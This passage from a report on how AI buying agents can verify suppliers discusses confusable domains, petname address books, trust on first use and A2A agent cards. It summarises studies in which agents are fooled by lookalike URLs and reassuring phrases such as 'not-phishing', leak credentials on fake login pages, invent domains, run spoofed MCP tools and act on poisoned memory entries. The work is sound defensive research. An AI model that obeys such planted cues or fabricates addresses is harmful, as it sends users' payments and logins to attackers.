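The remaining steps explain a mismatch. Unicode Technical Standard 39 defines a way to reduce a string to a "skeleton". The program splits accented letters into a base letter and an accent, replaces each character with a standard representative from a published table of confusable characters, and then splits any accented letters again. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. The Cyrillic о becomes a Latin o, the digit 1 becomes l, and m becomes the pair rn. The table turns the digit 0 into a capital O, so a program that checks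 domain names should also convert the skeletons to lower case. In the example the skeletons match, so the resemblance is very unlikely to be an innocent coincidence.

Edit distance is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. It catches typos that look different from the original, such as a missing letter. Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits under the usual definition, so a limit of one edit misses "feild" for "field".

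The table shows the results of the checks on links that claim to lead to Northfield. For skeletons and edit distance, the program compares only the name before the domain ending.

| Address | Registrable domain equals the one on file? | Skeletons equal? | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| shop.northfieldsupplies.example | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| northfeildsupplies.example | No | No | 2 |
| northfie1dsupplies.example | No | Yes | 1 |
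| xn--nrthfieldsupplies-zco.example | No | Yes | 1 |
| northfieldsupplies-orders.example | No | No | 7 |
| northfieldsupplies.test | No | Yes | 0 |
| northfieldsupplies.example.orders-desk.test | No | No | Large |
| northfieldsupplies.example, lapsed and resold | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Resemblance matters more when the agent has no domain on file for the party. It can then compare the new address with those of all known suppliers and warn the office manager about a near match. Searching for known names inside longer ones would also catch added words and subdomains, the two kinds of lookalike that skeletons and edit distance miss by the widest margin.

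*A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud, 2026) describes a filter of this kind for email. The filter extracts the registrable domain with the Public Suffix List and accepts the address at once if the domain is among 10,000 popular ones. Otherwise it looks for a popular domain at an edit distance of one, and then for any of twenty brand names in the subdomains. The slowest check, the comparison with all 10,000 domains, took about 51 microseconds on a laptop processor, so the time it takes is no reason to leave it out.

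Popularity is a poor substitute for an expected domain, though. The filter would accept the fake Wells Fargo page because its domain, google.com, is popular, and it could not detect an imitation of Northfield, whose domain is not popular. A distance of one also flags legitimate domains. For example, ping.com, which sells golf clubs, is one letter away from the search engine bing.com.

### Where the expected domain comes from

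This procedure works only if the domain on file is correct. That domain has to come from a source the forger could not have created or altered, such as an invoice the practice has already paid.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports 220,000 tests in which models had to decide whether to follow the link in an email. Some prompts told the model to check that the sender's domain matched the link's. The best of these caught 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate ones. But when senders had registered one domain and used it for both the address and the link, prompts that relied on matching lost up to half their detection rate. Among the detailed answers that let these emails through, 98% followed the reasoning the prompt had asked for. An email from orders@northfield-supplies.example that links to northfield-supplies.example passes the check whoever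 registered the domain, because the check only compares two parts of the same message.

Agents could also check WHOIS, the public record of who registered a domain. Mashood and Nabeel asked four Claude and Gemini models whether domains belonged to any of 36 frequently imitated brands. From memory, the models recognised between 8% and 26% of the brands' real domains and answered "no" to nearly everything else. They did far better with access to WHOIS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using WHOIS and web search, accepted 1,203 of 1,498 genuine domains and wrongly accepted one of 1,795 others.

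That result makes WHOIS look more reliable than it is, because Mashood and Nabeel had used WHOIS records to decide which domains were genuine. Registrants also supply their own details, and registrars generally confirm little more than a working email address or phone number. A forger who knew that agents relied on the company field could type "Northfield Supplies" into it.

### Language models as judges of addresses

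An agent without a checking program leaves the decision to its language model. Researchers have tested how well models make this decision, mostly with models that were already old by late 2026.

Kong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tried eleven kinds of malicious web address. Three used typing errors (an inserted letter, a changed letter and a repeated name, as in googlegoogle.com), and one used similar-looking characters. Two put a well-known address into the subdomain or the path of the attacker's site. Three put a reassuring phrase, such as "this-is-an-official-link", into the subdomain, the path or the parameters after the question mark. The last two used only a bare network address or a domain without suspicious words.

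In the basic set-up, a compromised travel assistant recommended the link to an auditor agent, which rated the risk. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, the attacks succeeded in 50.9% of runs without a defence, and in 66.1% on average when runs with three general-purpose defences were included. Two of the three defences increased the success rate. Addresses with an inserted letter succeeded in 92.5% of runs, and those with a famous name in the subdomain in 17.5%. In another set-up, the average success rate ranged from 27.3% for Qwen-Plus to about 94% for GPT-4o-mini. Each combination had only ten runs, so a reported 50% could reflect a true rate from about 20% to 80%. The averages are more reliable than the ranking of individual tricks.

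A much larger follow-up, *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), contains 61,845 disguised addresses built from real malicious domains, covering ten situations such as parcel tracking and food delivery. The disguises changed only the subdomain, path and parameters. Each address arrived in a friendly message ("please visit the official tracking page"), and a model playing a security assessor rated the risk. Across twelve models, the attacks succeeded between 32.9% and 99.9% of the time. Reassuring phrases succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for imitations of known sites.

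The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 2, so the scores don't show how current systems would perform. The lower end of the range also reflects a second step, in which the researchers had another model rewrite, up to ten times, any set of disguises that did poorly against a particular model. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 32.9% was about 14% before the rewriting. The benchmark scores only whether a model judges the address to be malicious, not what an agent would do on the page, although a real browsing agent opened three of the sites in a small trial. Every address in the benchmark is malicious, so a model that rejected all addresses, including legitimate ones, would get a perfect score.

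The same limitation affects URLGuard, the filter that Kong and colleagues propose. They trained a small Llama 2 model on 280 labelled addresses from the shopping situation, half of them harmless, and tested it on the other nine situations. Attack success rates fell by 81 percentage points on average, and to 14% or less in seven situations, but stayed at 61% for music and 70% for weather. Kong and colleagues don't report how many legitimate addresses the filter blocks, which matters because users would soon turn off a shopping assistant that rejected a quarter of honest shops.

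Newer models do better but still fail often. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested agents' judgement and also recorded whether they typed passwords into the wrong site. They invented fifteen services, built real and fake login pages for each, and asked agents to log in at a given address. Claude Sonnet 5 gave away account details in 19.9% of the fake cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.2%, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 40.6% and GPT-5.6-luna in 49.9%. The table breaks these rates down by the flaw that showed the page was fake.

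| Flaw in the login page or its address | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right host, but plain http | 87.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Wrong ending | 34.4% | 43.8% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| Page names a different service from the host | 15.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Service's name in a subdomain | 9.4% | 21.9% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| Network address instead of a domain | 6.2% | 34.4% | 31.2% | 43.8% |
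| One-letter misspelling | 6.2% | 9.4% | 18.8% | 43.8% |
| Similar characters | 0.0% | 15.6% | 21.9% | 43.8% |
| Certificate warning | 0.0% | 9.4% | 56.2% | 50.0% |

The wrong-ending row is partly unfair to the models, because the services are fictional and in half of the tests the agent wasn't told the official domain, so it couldn't know which ending was right. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the official domain and told the agent to compare, Opus 4.8's leaks fell from 46.9% to 12.0%, and Sonnet 5's from 31.2% to 12.5%. Both models also became more willing to log in to genuine sites. Opus had wrongly held back in 18.8% of those cases, and now never did. General advice to act safely had much less effect, and Opus's leaks rose slightly.

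The remaining gap seems to come mostly from plain http, which made up one-eighth of the fake cases. The instruction didn't cover encryption. A line of ordinary code that refuses http would close this gap without relying on the model's judgement.

An agent that refuses a fake page still has to reach the real one to order the gloves. In a further test, agents found a phishing email about a genuine task and had the right address available in their records or in an older email. The best performer, GPT-5-mini, reached the real site without leaking anything in only 27.7% of cases. Its success rate was 38.1% when its records held the full login address and 17.3% when it had to find the domain in old mail. The practice would therefore benefit from storing addresses in a form that the agent can open directly.

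Words in a web address may sway a model even when it has been given the official domain. *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) added phrases such as "not-phishing" and "official" to misspelled brand domains and collected 622,080 verdicts from five open-weight models. To separate the effect of a phrase's meaning from that of its length, the study compared each phrase with a harmless one of the same shape, such as "not-archived". In one setting, Llama 3.3 70B had the real domain but raised alerts for only 44.8% of names containing denials such as "not-phishing", compared with 90.2% for the harmless phrases. When the model didn't have the real domain, "official" and similar words increased alerts by 65.6 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B barely reacted to either kind of phrase once it had the real domain.

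In that same setting, Llama had flagged every misspelled domain without an added phrase and none of the official ones, so it would have scored perfectly on an ordinary accuracy test. A string comparison would have rejected every fake, with or without the phrases, because none of them is identical to the official domain.

### Addresses that models invent

Models sometimes supply a wrong address themselves, without a forger sending a link. In 2025 Netcraft, a company that tracks phishing, asked models of the GPT-4.1 family ordinary questions about where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 97 different domains in the answers, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or empty, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. The answers were less accurate for smaller banks and credit unions than for global brands, presumably because these institutions appear less often in training data.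 A regional dental wholesaler would probably be at the same disadvantage.

When asked for Wells Fargo's login address, the AI search engine Perplexity put a fake page at the top of its answer. The error came from its web search, not from the model's memory, so giving a model web access does not by itself solve the problem.

Models with better recall still invent domains when they can't supply enough real ones. Mashood and Nabeel asked for exactly 50 domains per brand, which encourages a model to make some up if the brand has fewer or the model can recall fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 82% right on average, but the later Sonnet 4.6 got only 54%, with perfect results for some well-known brands and fabricated domains for smaller ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 74% to 5% when it had a search tool that kept timing out, because it filled the gaps with plausible names. Recall is much better for the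 single main domain of well-known technology brands, though still too unreliable a basis for sending money: the five models that Chiba and colleagues tested got between 54 and 61 of 64 right.

An attacker can register a domain that a language model has invented and wait for visitors. *Phantom Squatting*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined how many such domains are available. The team gave two small models from 2025 a total of 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and got 2.1 million addresses. Scanners already listed 13,229 of them (about 0.6%) as malicious. Another 809,455 led nowhere, and the team derived about 250,000 unregistered domains from these.

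The last figure is hard to reconcile with the others. In Unit 42's breakdown, only 10.8% of the dead addresses, or about 87,000, had an unregistered root domain. The rest were made-up pages or subdomains on existing domains. The prompts were also designed to draw out mistakes, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

The individual cases are more persuasive. On 8 March 2026 the models invented a domain for a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March somebody registered it and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected card details and identity documents. In another case, somebody registered the domain 51 days after the models invented it, and the site offered a malicious Android app.

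Unit 42's evidence doesn't show that attackers exploited the models' errors, although the OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, describes it that way. Criminals registered names that models also produced, but a criminal would think of names such as a brand followed by "-login" or "business" anyway. In a case involving a bank in the United Arab Emirates, the criminal registered the domain 11 months before the models produced it. None of the published cases shows a victim who arrived because a model recommended the address.

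An agent with a payment card faces the same danger however the criminal chose the domain name. The checking program has no way to distinguish an address the model recalled from one in the practice's records. If the program takes its expected domain from the model's memory, the comparison will succeed, the certificate will be valid, and the order will go to whoever registered the name.

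## Petnames and remembered keys

A program that compares web addresses needs a correct domain to compare against, and somebody has to save it first. Phone users already do this with numbers. A call from a saved number appears as "Mum" because the phone's owner typed that name, and a stranger who claims to be Mum cannot change the entry. A petname system likewise lets its user name domains, public keys and other identifiers, and an agent could use one as its address book.

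### Three kinds of name

*Petnames* (Lemmer-Webber, Miller and colleagues, 2025) defines a petname system as a database that links readable names to secure identifiers in both directions, together with the interfaces that use it. The system sorts names by who supplies them. The user gives a petname to an identifier, and no outsider can change it. An edge name comes from someone the user already knows, and the software shows whom it came from, as in "Accountant ⇒ Northfield Supplies". A proposed name comes from the party itself or arrives in a message. The words "Northfield Supplies" in an email's sender field are a proposed name, whoever sent the email.

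*Security Usability of Petname Systems* (Ferdous, Jøsang and colleagues, 2009) traces the idea to Mark Miller and others at Electric Communities, a company that built online worlds in the 1990s. Miller set out the structure in 2000, and Marc Stiegler wrote a fuller account in 2005. Until then, people had mostly passed the idea on by word of mouth, according to Financial Cryptography's *Marc Stiegler* (2005). These early accounts use "nickname" for the name a party picks for itself.

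Each identifier has exactly one petname. *Pet Names*, an unsigned page that appears to reproduce part of Stiegler's essay, explains that if one key had two petnames, it would be unclear which one the software should display. The forward lookup turns "Northfield" into a domain or key when the practice places an order. The reverse lookup runs when somebody else contacts the practice, and it returns either "Northfield" or nothing. A browser bookmark provides only the forward lookup. It opens the right shop, but it doesn't show a user who reaches a shop through a link whether that shop is the bookmarked one.

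Software has to make the different kinds of name look different so that users don't mistake one for another. In Goblin Chat, an experimental chat program, a petname appears in a solid box, and a proposed name appears in a dashed box after a question mark. According to *Implementation of a Petnames System in an existing chat application*, edge names appear only on a person's profile page, each beside the name of whoever supplied it. In *Petname Systems*, Tallon shows a chat with two Alices. One is the user's friend, whose name is in a solid box. The other has only proposed the name for herself, and her profile shows the edge name "Mallet (do not trust)" from the user's friend Bob.

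Lemmer-Webber and colleagues illustrate this with a pizza order. Dr Nym scans the code on an advertisement for a restaurant called Pizza Piano. Her phone shows the number as "bizdir ⇒ Pizza Piano East", an edge name from a business directory she uses. The directory checks its listings, so she calls and pays. Later the restaurant calls Ben, who is collecting the pizzas and doesn't use that directory. Caller ID gives the proposed name "Pizza Piano", but Ben has already dealt with another branch, so his phone displays "Pizza Piano.2". He can't be sure who is calling, which would matter if the caller wanted his card number, but the caller only wants to replace the olives, so he agrees to mushrooms.

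Ferdous and colleagues describe a buyer who trusts PayPal but not the shop that redirects them to a payment page. The browser shows the petname the buyer gave PayPal if the page is at paypal.com, but shows no petname if it is at paypa1.com, a lookalike that replaces the letter l with the digit 1. A person may not notice that the petname is missing, but ordinary code can treat an empty result as a reason to stop.

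### Local names in SDSI

The arrow in an edge name derives from SDSI, a security design. *SDSI* (Rivest and Lampson, 1996) objected to schemes that needed a single worldwide hierarchy of certificates. In its design, anyone with a key can name other keys as they like, so two people can use alice-smith for different keys. People can also link their lists of names. A user who has saved Bob's key can refer to the key that Bob calls Alice as "bob's alice", and Bob signs a certificate that confirms the link. Domain names are treated as the list of one party, written DNS!!, that everybody knows.

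Rivest and Lampson wanted people to examine the evidence for a new key by hand. They expected a typical user to do this perhaps 5 to 20 times, since linked lists would supply the other keys. That was a 1996 guess about individuals, and a business may have more than 20 suppliers.

In SDSI, a user can also define "tim" as whichever key MIT calls Tim-Black, so that the name follows MIT's updates. This saves the user work, but it lets MIT, or a thief with MIT's key, redirect the name. Alternatively, the user can attach a hash of the expected value, and the software reports an error if the value changes, even legitimately. An agent that remembers suppliers' keys faces the same choice.

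A commenter at Schneier on Security (2006) argued that SDSI lacks the reverse lookup of a true petname system. Software could search an SDSI list backwards, but SDSI allows several names for one key, so the search might return more than one.

Recent naming proposals for agents mostly use names that everyone shares. *NANDA Adaptive Resolver* makes an agent's name independent of the context in which somebody looks it up, and Song and Yuan (2026), in *Agent Name System (ANS)*, give each name to the first party that registers it. (Their ANS is unrelated to GoDaddy's.) The research lab Ink & Switch prefers personal lists, in which one musician might save a bandmate as "Becky Trombone" and another as "Becky 101B". The two approaches can coexist, because a petname can point to a shared name such as a domain. The practice would most likely use a petname this way today.

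### Browser tools and tests with people

Close's *Petname Tool* described an add-on that put a text field in the browser's toolbar. On an https site, the user could type a note such as "small payments", and the note reappeared on a green background at every later visit. On all other sites, the field showed "untrusted". No website could write in the field. Close also suggested putting an unguessable tartan behind the toolbar so that a page could not draw a convincing copy of it.

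The tool had to recognise a site after routine changes. Many sites used several domains and had to be able to replace their keys, so Close identified a site by the certificate authority's key and the organisation named in the certificate. Ferdous and colleagues, who examined the add-on in 2009, report instead that it used a hash of the site's own public key, so a new certificate made the petname disappear. They may have seen a later version. Either way, a badly chosen identifier stops the tool from recognising honest sites. Sites often change keys when they renew their certificates, so a petname tied to the site's key could now fail more than once a year. Close's identifier fails only when a site changes its organisation details or moves to another certificate authority.

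Ferdous and colleagues checked the Petname Tool and a similar add-on, TrustBar, against 18 requirements for petname systems. By their count, the Petname Tool met 10 and TrustBar 13. Both let a user give two sites the same petname, which then can't tell the sites apart, although the Petname Tool displayed a warning first. Experts did the inspection, so it doesn't show how ordinary users would have fared. The developers of Goblin Chat acknowledge that they also lack user testing.

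In *Johnny 2* (2005), Simson Garfinkel and Robert Miller tested remembered keys by giving novices an email program that coloured messages according to whether it had seen the signer's key before. The colours made people significantly less likely to fall for impostors overall, but messages from addresses they had never seen still fooled them. An agent's address book has the same weakness at first contact, when it has no stored key to compare.

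### Trust on first use

Administrators control remote computers with a program called SSH, which remembers keys automatically. On the first connection, according to Oracle's *Working With known_hosts*, the program displays a fingerprint, a short hash of the server's public key, and asks whether to continue. The user can answer yes or no, or paste in a fingerprint obtained elsewhere for the program to compare. If the user accepts, SSH stores the key in a file and stops asking. If the server later presents a different key, SSH by default refuses to connect.

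Engineers call this trust on first use. It needs no certificate authority, and it protects every connection after the first. But if an attacker answers the first connection, SSH stores the attacker's key and later warns the user when the genuine server answers.

A legitimate key change triggers the same warning as an attack. Users saw this warning in March 2023, when GitHub, a site where programmers share code, replaced one of its SSH keys after accidentally exposing the private half. Cargo, the package manager for the Rust programming language, saves its users some of the work of checking keys. Its code includes the current keys of well-known hosts and a list of keys that hosts have abandoned. Cargo rejects the abandoned keys because users may still have them in their own files.

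Some older kinds of software agents already rely on remembered keys. VOLTTRON is a platform for agents that manage equipment such as heating systems. Its *Known Hosts File* describes a command that lets a user enter a platform's address and key once, before any agent connects. This avoids blind trust on first use, provided the user got the key from a reliable source.

### Logins that work at only one domain

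Password managers also remember parties. A manager stores each password with the domain where the user created it and offers the password only when the domain matches. Close proposed going further by having the browser invent the passwords and fill them in. Users would never learn the passwords, so they couldn't type them into a fake site.

Passkeys come close to this. The user's device creates a separate key pair for each site and ties it to the site's domain. At login the site sends a random number, the browser adds the address it is connected to, and the device signs the result. On a lookalike domain the browser finds no passkey to use, and a signature made for one domain does not work at another. Engineers call such logins origin-bound. Six-digit codes from an app lack this protection because a user can type them into a lookalike site.

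That difference matters even to experts. Willison (2025) recounts how the security researcher Troy Hunt, tired at the time, entered his login details and one-time code on mailchimp-sso.com, a fake login page for his mailing-list service. The attacker then exported his subscriber list. Hunt's password manager had not offered to fill in the login, but he carried on because legitimate companies also move their login pages to new domains, and users get used to filling in passwords by hand.

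An agent can bypass this protection in the same way if its model can read the password. The agents in CredLeakBench could type account details into fake pages only because they had access to those details. If separate software holds the login and releases it only to the stored domain, the model can't give the login away even if a fake page completely fools it.

This protection depends on the software finding a login stored for the shop's domain. A successful login proves nothing about the shop, because a fake shop can pretend to accept any password. The protection also doesn't cover guest orders, which involve no login, and Close notes that users still have to check the petname before they enter a card number.

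### An address book for an agent

An agent's address book needs the same kinds of names as a person's, and rules about who may change each entry. Northfield's record might look like this.

| Field | Example | Who may set or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Petname | Northfield gloves | Office manager |
| Domain and ordering page | northfieldsupplies.example/trade | Office manager |
| Sales agent's public key | A hash of the key | Office manager |
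| Expected protections | https, signed agent card | Software may add; only the office manager may remove |
| Limits | Reorders up to $400, no subscriptions | Office manager |
| Telephone number | From a paid invoice | Office manager |
| Source of the record | Invoice paid on 3 March 2025 | Software, when it creates the record |
| Edge names | Accountant ⇒ Northfield Supplies | The accountant |
| Proposed name | Northfield Supplies, Official Trade Store | Northfield, or anyone who writes to the practice |
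| Order history | 12 boxes on 4 November | Software |

A company may have several domains and keys, so limiting each petname to one identifier is too strict. Lemmer-Webber and colleagues allow a contact to hold several identifiers as long as the mapping still works in both directions. The software can ensure this by giving each contact a unique petname and letting each identifier belong to only one contact, so that any domain or key leads to at most one petname.

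The office manager controls the fields that determine where an order goes. *MAGIQ* (2026), a proposed system for governing agents, similarly has the user set each agent's contact policies when registering it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) applies the idea to outside tools. Its software checks a server's signed credentials against a key installed in advance and lets the agent use only the tools on a fixed list for that server.

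Solid and dashed boxes mean little to a language model, and a web page could imitate a text label by including the words "saved contact: Northfield gloves". The payment and login tools should therefore accept only a reference to a record, and ordinary code should fetch the domain from that record. When the office manager must approve something, the software should show the petname in a part of the screen that neither the model nor a website can write to, as Close's toolbar did.

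### First contact

Suppose the practice has just installed its agent, and the book is empty. The office manager asks for gloves from Northfield Supplies. The software finds no record, so the agent searches the web and lists the wholesaler, the hardware shop and the marketplace seller, all marked as proposed names. The office manager finds the domain on an old invoice and saves the wholesaler as "Northfield gloves".

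The address book did not help with that choice. Close says that the Petname Tool does not help people form new relationships, and no later petname design has solved the problem. The address book does reduce how often the practice has to make such a choice, from once per order to once per supplier, so the practice can spend a few minutes on each one.

The practice could import all its suppliers from its accounting software, but that would also import any fraudster the practice had paid by mistake. Alternatively, it could use edge names. If its accountant shares a directory of suppliers, the agent can show "Accountant ⇒ Northfield Supplies" beside the right candidate. An edge name is only as reliable as the accountant's checks, and it can go out of date. In Goblin Chat, someone who stops sharing edge names appears to be offline, and the other side gets no notice that sharing has stopped. The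 practice could therefore still see an edge name for a supplier that the accountant has since removed.

### The next order

The following month the office manager again types "reorder gloves from Northfield Supplies, same as last time". The model now has to choose from the records in the book, and it picks "Northfield gloves". It may still choose the wrong record, but as long as it can choose only from the book, its mistakes lead to a supplier the office manager has approved, not an impostor.

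Code then opens the stored ordering page, checks the certificate and the host name, and fills in the login. If Northfield's sales agent publishes a signed agent card, the code checks the signature against the stored key. According to AG2, which makes software for building agents, the signature stays with the card, so it remains valid after the card passes through a cache or a registry. The sales agent offers 20% off for a twelve-month standing order. The record rules out subscriptions, so the buyer's agent has to ask before accepting.

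That week an email arrives with a link to northfield-supplies.example and a request to pay an overdue bill. The reverse lookup finds no record for the hyphenated domain. The agent can tell the office manager that an unknown party is using the name of a known supplier without judging whether the email sounds genuine.

The agent must not use petnames in instructions it sends outside the practice. If it asks the accountant's agent to pay "Northfield", the accountant's software may have saved a different Northfield under that name. Goblin Chat avoids this problem by replacing each petname with the address it stands for before sending a message. Each recipient's program then displays the recipient's own name for that address. Agents that delegate work could do the same.

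### When a key or domain changes

A record that holds only a domain needs little upkeep, because it stays valid when Northfield renews its certificate. But it offers no protection if the domain lapses and a stranger buys it. Storing the sales agent's public key protects against this, because the stranger doesn't have the matching private key.

The stranger could respond by publishing an agent card with no signature. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) addresses a similar trick in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. It proposes that the client record that a server once presented valid credentials and issue a warning if they later disappear. The "expected protections" field in Northfield's record serves the same purpose. For a payment, the software should stop, because a warning is too weak.

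Northfield will sometimes replace its key for good reasons. It can use the old key to sign a statement that names the new one, and the software can check that signature. A thief with the old key could sign a similar statement, so the office manager should still confirm the change by calling the number in the record, not one from the announcement. If Northfield has lost the old key, a call is the main option left. After a theft, the software should keep the old key on a list of rejected keys, as Cargo does, so nobody adds it again from an old document.

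### Two parties with one name

Petnames stay unique because the software rejects duplicates, but any number of parties can propose the same name. Ben's phone dealt with this by adding a number. The user can then see that a second Pizza Piano exists, but not which of the two is genuine.

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, tested what models do when they have only proposed names to go on. They connected each of five models to two MCP servers. One offered a legitimate tool for fetching and storing data. The other belonged to an attacker, who could choose only the name, description and input format of a rival tool. The attacks worked best when the rival tool had the same name as the legitimate one, a fitting description and a compatible input format. In those cases, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often ran the attacker's tool, Claude Sonnet 5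 more often asked the user to clarify, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did both.

Asking the user is safer than guessing, but as Anbiaee and colleagues point out, it does not establish who provides the tool. If two suppliers are both listed as "Northfield Supplies", an office manager can only guess too. With an address book, the agent can instead ask whether to use the supplier saved as "Northfield gloves" or consider a new party.

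More informative proposed names would also help a little. *Agent Naming Convention* (Kaminski, 2026) uses the name github:peterkaminski.freya for an agent called Freya that belongs to the GitHub user peterkaminski. The draft treats the name as a claim that a separate signature has to prove, and warns about lookalikes such as peterkaminskl.

### Will anyone keep the list up to date?

People tire of maintaining lists of petnames. A developer known as ianG built a payment system on petnames and reported in *Petnames & Zooko's triangle* (2013) that it did not yet work well in practice. Users needed at least one petname for each of their own accounts, payment instruments and identities, and for each of their counterparties' as well. They also wanted to refer to accounts by the names the owners had given them. Once the system displayed those names, an attacker could label an account "Alice's shop"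 just as Alice could.

The same problem affects products for AI agents. Sematext sells a monitor that compares the hosts an agent contacts with a list of trusted hosts, which the customer has to fill in to get any benefit. The list starts empty, so at first every legitimate host counts as untrusted, and Sematext turns off notifications about untrusted hosts by default.

A buying agent has an easier task than ianG's users because it can do the clerical work. After a successful order, it can draft a record, attach the invoice, and leave the office manager a single decision. It needs records only for parties that the dental practice pays or logs in to, which are a small fraction of the websites the agent reads.

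### What exists for AI agents

No study of petnames for AI agents appears to have been published, so the case for them rests on how they work and on experience with human users. The closest working system may be x0x, a messaging network for agents. In Saorsa Labs' *x0x 0.19.47*, each user's device keeps its own list of contacts, each with a label and one of four trust levels (blocked, unknown, known or trusted). The user can also pin a contact to particular machines, and the software then rejects that contact's messages from any other machine. Trust in a contact doesn't extend to that contact's friends, who start as unknown.

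This is a contact list and not quite a petname system. It has no edge names, and the code of *x0x 0.18.2* lets a user give two contacts the same label. Direct messages also arrive without a trust level, so an agent that acts on them has to run the reverse lookup itself, and a developer could forget to add that step. The code is stricter about stolen keys. A user who revokes a contact's key can't undo it, and the contact stays blocked even if the user adds it again.

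### False entries in an agent's memory

An attacker who gets northfield-supplies.example saved under "Northfield gloves" doesn't need to forge anything afterwards. The address book would then favor the impostor over the real Northfield, whose domain would show up as unknown.

The danger is greatest when an agent keeps its records as ordinary notes. Many agents have a memory where the model writes down facts for later tasks. If a web page states that Northfield has moved to a new address, the model may write this down and read the note next month with no sign that it came from a stranger. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan and colleagues planted false entries in a cryptocurrency agent's memory and got it to send later payments to an attacker.

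A seller can also influence the model without stating anything false. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) describes how an agent could come to trust a tool server over many harmless exchanges, and how the server could then exploit that trust. The server's key and domain stay the same throughout. Limits in the address book help because they don't loosen automatically after a run of good orders.

The address book should therefore be separate from the model's notes. The model may propose new records or changes, but they should take effect only when the office manager approves them on a screen that shows the old value, the new value and the source. A new domain should not be approved if its only source is an email that links to it. The office manager could still be deceived, but suppliers change their domains rarely enough that the manager can check each request carefully.

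Who can change the contact list matters as much as how it is displayed. In x0x, any program that holds the local access token can add a contact or mark one as trusted, and Saorsa Labs lists the lack of finer permissions as a current limitation. An agent that can look up a supplier can therefore apparently also change the supplier's entry, even when it is following instructions from a web page.

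## Names and descriptions that counterparties write themselves

An address book like the dental practice's stores the name Northfield gives itself in a separate field, which has no effect on where orders go. Much of the software that connects agents instead downloads a description that the other party wrote and uses it to decide whom to contact. This can fail because a program treats the name in the description as an identifier, or because a language model treats the rest as true.

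### The agent card, field by field

In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), this description is called the agent card. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), more than 150 organisations support the protocol, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026. Northfield would publish its card at a fixed address, northfieldsupplies.example/.well-known/agent-card.json. A buyer's agent can download the card from there, get a copy from a registry, or use a copy configured in advance.

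Version 1.0 has fourteen fields, eight of them required. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) classifies four of the fields as free text that a language model will read. The table shows what Northfield might put in each field.

| Field | Compulsory? | Northfield's entry | Free text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | Northfield Supplies | Yes |
| description | Yes | Takes trade orders for dental supplies | Yes |
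| skills | Yes | "Order gloves", with a description, keywords and sample requests | Yes |
| provider | No | The company's name and website | Yes |
| supportedInterfaces | Yes | Addresses that accept requests, in order of preference | No |
| version | Yes | 2.1.0 | No |
| capabilities | Yes | Optional features, such as sending replies in stages | No |
| defaultInputModes | Yes | Text | No |
| defaultOutputModes | Yes | Text | No |
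| securitySchemes | No | Login methods that the agent accepts | No |
| securityRequirements | No | The login method that a buyer must use | No |
| signatures | No | Digital signatures on the card | No |
| documentationUrl | No | Link to a manual | No |
| iconUrl | No | Link to a logo | No |

Northfield fills in all fourteen fields itself, and A2A doesn't require anyone to check them. An impostor can put Northfield's name in the provider field and its own address in supportedInterfaces.

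The card also has no field for a permanent agent identifier. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference page describes the name only as "human-readable" and lists a unique id for each skill, but that id identifies the skill, not the agent offering it.

The skills field matters most for winning business, because other agents read it when deciding where to send work. Ghumare tells developers that the sample requests in this field are "closer to product copy than to documentation".

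The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets an agent offer a second, extended card to clients that have logged in. This card may list extra skills and may differ from client to client. The client should then use it in place of the public card, so a buyer who screens only the public card will miss text that its model reads later.

### What a signature adds

A signature lets a buyer detect changes to a card. As Ghumare describes the process, the publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same card always produces the same string of characters. It signs that string with a private key and adds the signature to the card, with a label for the key and, in Ghumare's example, the web address of a file that contains the matching public key. The buyer's software puts the card it received into the same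 form, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues say that a signature establishes who published a card, but that holds only if the buyer already knows whose key produced the signature. An impostor can sign a card too, just as it can sign a record in AGNTCY's directory. It can copy Northfield's card, substitute its own ordering address and key file, and produce a valid signature. The buyer's software will detect this only if it compares the key, or the domain that hosts the key file, with its record for Northfield.

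Signing also does nothing to make a card true. Northfield could sign a card that promises next-day delivery and then take three weeks.

A buyer that downloads the card over HTTPS from northfieldsupplies.example already has good evidence of where the card came from. The signature is more useful when the card comes through a registry or cache, whose operator might alter it. According to AG2, a tampered card could send requests to another host, drop a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. In AG2's software, signing and checking are separate, optional settings, so Northfield may sign its card while its customers' agents never check the signature.

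### When a program uses the name as an identifier

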